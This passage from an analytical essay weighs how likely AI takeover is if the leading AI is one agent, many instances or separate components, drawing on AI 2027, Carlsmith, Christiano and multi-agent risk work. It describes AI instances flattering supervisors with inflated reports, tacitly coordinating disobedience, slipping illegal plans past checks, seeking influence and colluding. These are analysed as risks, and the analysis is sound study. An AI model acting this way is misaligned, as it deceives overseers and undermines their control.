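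The goals that Agent-4 develops matter most for step 4, but they are the least certain part of the story. Lifland recalls giving those particular goals a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent, and says the team went in expecting misalignment and found it hard to change that view. *AI 2027* is useful for showing how a collective could come to have an unintended goal, but it is much weaker evidence that this would happen.

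### Why instances of one model fail together

All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so a flaw in one instance is probably present in the others. Their answers can still differ, because they receive different inputs and the software chooses their words partly at random.

Keeping each task small does nothing to change this. Suppose that 1,000 electricity companies each use an AI system to balance supply and demand, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake on any given day. The table compares systems with independent faults and instances of one model that all fail in the same unusual weather:

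| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| A typical day | About 10 companies fail | None fail |
| The worst day in 100 | Fewer than 30 fail | All 1,000 fail |
| Failure rate in a test of one system | 1% | 1% |

Neighbouring companies could cover for ten failures, but nobody could cover for a thousand. Testing one system at a time would not reveal this difference. The experiments on consistency are also relevant, because erratic mistakes largely cancel out over many instances, while a mistake the model makes every time accumulates.

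The electricity failure is an accident, because the model had the right goal but too little information about the weather. Instances can also share a fault in their goals. Suppose training has rewarded reports that please supervisors, and a thousand instances each write one report a week that makes their results look slightly better than they are. None has a plan or remembers last week's report, but managers across the company end up with too favorable a picture of it. Agent-3 does something similar in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to test Agent-4, but Agent-3 is better at producing results that look good than at working out what is true.

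This is misalignment in bounded tasks, and it could do serious damage in a fast takeoff if the reports were about safety. But it falls well short of a takeover, because instances that flatter their supervisors don't necessarily gather resources or change tactics when someone corrects them. Shared weights also make repairs easier once somebody notices the fault, since one corrected model can replace every faulty instance at once.

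The similarity is more dangerous if the instances can reason about it. An instance that decides it has a good opportunity to disobey might infer that thousands of others are reaching the same decision. They could then act together without exchanging a message, even if the company had cut off all communication between them. The instances would already need a reason to disobey, so shared weights can spread an unintended goal but don't explain where it comes from.

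### Carlsmith's premises and separate components

The case for misalignment looks weakest when the leading AI is a set of components. Carlsmith's argument shows why, because it makes the type of AI system an explicit premise. In outline, it runs like this:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan as agents, and understand what they could gain from power over people and the world.
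2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

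Carlsmith first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. The argument doesn't require a fast takeoff, a single winner or a system that improves itself.

The argument does require agentic planning, which Carlsmith defines as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't using the plan to achieve anything. If the leading AI consists of components that translate, predict and check proofs, the systems described in premise 1 may play no important part, in which case the later premises would not apply. Such components can still fail badly, but they will not try to hide the failure or stop people from repairing it.

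Carlsmith writes that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if agents of this kind turned out not to be uniquely useful, and takes the possibility seriously. Many tasks don't seem to need agentic planning, and people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a given job.

A system can plan as an agent even if none of its parts does. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the work of its chief executive with four components. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. No component is trying to make the company rich within the law, but the whole system is, because its designers built it to do that.

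Such a system could also acquire an aim that its designers did not intend. Suppose the generator considers a million plans, of which 100,000 are illegal and extremely profitable. If the legal check catches 99.9 per cent of the illegal plans, about 100 get through. The system then picks the plan with the highest earnings, which will probably be one of those 100. Every component has done its bounded job, yet the system as a whole searches for profitable crimes that its check will miss.

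Engineers would have a better chance of catching this in a modular system than in a single trained network. They can read the plan as it passes between components, or replace the legal check with real judges. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people from such systems as the other parts get faster, and a judge who has to approve a plan every few seconds can do little to review it.

### A planner inside, or a builder outside

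One component may also be a planner that steers the rest, like the overseer Ngo pictured. If the planner has lasting goals, steps 3 and 4 apply to it, and the other components are its tools. This arrangement is quite likely, because something has to coordinate the work and a general model is good at that.

Even so, such a planner is weaker than a unified agent with the same abilities. It depends on other systems to carry out its plans, and its owner can apply Drexler's safeguards, such as starting it fresh for each project or asking a different model for a competing plan. During a takeoff, though, a company that believed its rival was two months behind might well drop these safeguards.

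Somebody could also use the components to build an agent with an open-ended goal, as Drexler accepted. Carlsmith adds that once less cautious developers had deployed such agents, competition would tempt cautious ones to do the same.

An agent that arrived this way would not start with the lead. Drexler expected defenders to have very capable services by then, and Carlsmith stresses that an agent's success in seeking power depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its own abilities. So steps 3 and 4 can still hold in a world of components, but step 2 remains weak unless the new agent improves much faster than everything around it or arrives before the defenders are ready.

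On balance, building AI from components lowers the risk, but the word "component" is a poor guide to how much. A company can honestly describe its AI as a collection of bounded services even if it has built a planner that pursues one objective for years.

### Dangers that need no unified agent

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways for people to lose control without any single AI taking over. In the slower one, AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, while what they really want remains hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and get fewer reports instead of fewer crimes. As more institutions work like this, people gradually lose the ability to understand what is happening and change course.

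In Christiano's faster version, training produces many systems that seek influence because doing so helped them score well. They behave usefully as long as that serves them. Then a war or a major cyberattack disrupts normal controls, some systems start to misbehave, and others follow as the situation gets worse. The systems don't need a joint plan to fail together, because they have similar motives and the same crisis affects them all.

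*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, goes further and argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and every one did exactly what its owner wanted. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Citizens who objected would have less to bargain with, and each loss of influence would make the next one harder to resist.

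The process fits a slow transition better than a one-year takeoff, because governments and employers rarely change that quickly. A fast takeoff could still start the process by making human labour much less valuable before anyone had agreed on another way to protect people's influence.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure between AI systems. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals fail to work together, as when two programs that run neighbouring power grids each rely on the other to supply extra electricity. In conflict, the systems have different goals. For example, systems that advise rival armies might each treat the other's precautions as preparations for war. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

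Whether misalignment outweighs the other dangers depends partly on which of these count as misalignment. Carlsmith uses the term for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with an AI system's objectives. A missile that skilfully follows the wrong target is a good comparison, and a nuclear plant that melts down is not. Using that test, the dangers sort roughly like this:

| Danger | Usual category | What would change it |
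|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursue a measurable stand-in | Misalignment, if training gave them the wrong goal | Structural, if owners chose the target and competition holds them to it |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together | Misalignment | Misuse, if someone trained them to seek influence |
| People lose their bargaining power | Structural | Misalignment, if AI systems promote the change for unintended goals |
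| Miscoordination | Accident | Structural, if rivalry prevents a common standard |
| Conflict | Structural | Misuse, if an owner orders an attack |
| Collusion | Misalignment, if no developer intended the aim | Misuse, if the owners wanted it |
| Instances share a gap in knowledge | Accident | Misalignment, if the shared fault is in their aims |

Some cases are hard to classify as either misalignment or structural failure because only a group has the aim. No copy of Agent-4 has a drive to survive, but the collective does. The collective is misaligned if it counts as an AI system, but if only the copies count, each with its own small task, much of the same catastrophe looks structural. The philosophical question of when a group is an agent therefore affects how large the risk from misalignment appears.

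The label also affects what people should do. Better training could remove an unintended goal, but it would not give citizens back their bargaining power or stop two armies from misreading each other. Carlsmith disagrees with making problems between many people and many AI systems the main focus, and would feel substantially better if developers could at least make each system do what they intended. His view seems reasonable for Christiano's influence-seeking systems, but such control would be much less reassuring in the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, where the systems already do what their owners intend.

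### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much the form of the leading AI could matter. Suppose the lead has a 30 per cent chance of taking the form of one agent, a 50 per cent chance of being many instances, and a 20 per cent chance of being separate components. Suppose also that a takeover by misaligned AI is most likely with one agent and least likely with components:

| Form | Chance of this form | Takeover risk in this form | Contribution to the total |
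|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Many instances | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Separate components | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.196 |

If a single agent were certain, the risk would be 0.30. Uncertainty about the form lowers that by about a third, and just over half of the remaining risk comes from the case of many instances. The 0.20 risk for that case assumes that the instances often combine into something that acts as a unit. If they seldom do, and the risk in that case is only 0.05, the total falls to 0.121.

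The ranking also depends on the other sources of catastrophe. Suppose misuse, accidents and structural causes together carry a risk of 0.08, or 0.15 if capable AI in many hands makes them worse. Adding the risks counts a catastrophe with two causes twice, but it is good enough for a rough comparison:

| Assumptions | Misalignment | Other sources | Misalignment's share of the summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
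| One agent is certain | 0.30 | 0.08 | 79% |
| All three forms are possible | 0.196 | 0.08 | 71% |
| Instances seldom combine | 0.121 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Instances seldom combine, and other sources are worse | 0.121 | 0.15 | 45% |

With these numbers, doubt about the single agent is not enough to overturn the conclusion that misalignment dominates. Misalignment's share falls below half only if instances seldom combine and the other dangers also grow. The last row somewhat favours the critics, because it applies the higher value of 0.15 to all three forms. If the other sources rise to 0.15 only when separate components lead, their average is 0.094 and misalignment's share is 56 per cent.

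The result is quite different for someone who is sure that components will lead. Misalignment then has a risk of 0.03 against at least 0.08 for everything else, so its share of the total is at most 27 per cent. But the 0.03 depends on how many such systems contain a hidden planner. It is the figure one would get if a tenth of them contained a planner as dangerous as a single agent and the rest posed no takeover risk. If half of them contained one, the risk with components would be 0.15, and misalignment would be about level with the other sources even at their higher figure.

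How cases are classified can matter as much as any of these estimates. Suppose that 0.05 of the 0.15 in the last row of the table comes from AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Counting those cases as misalignment raises its share from 45 to 63 per cent without changing the total risk.
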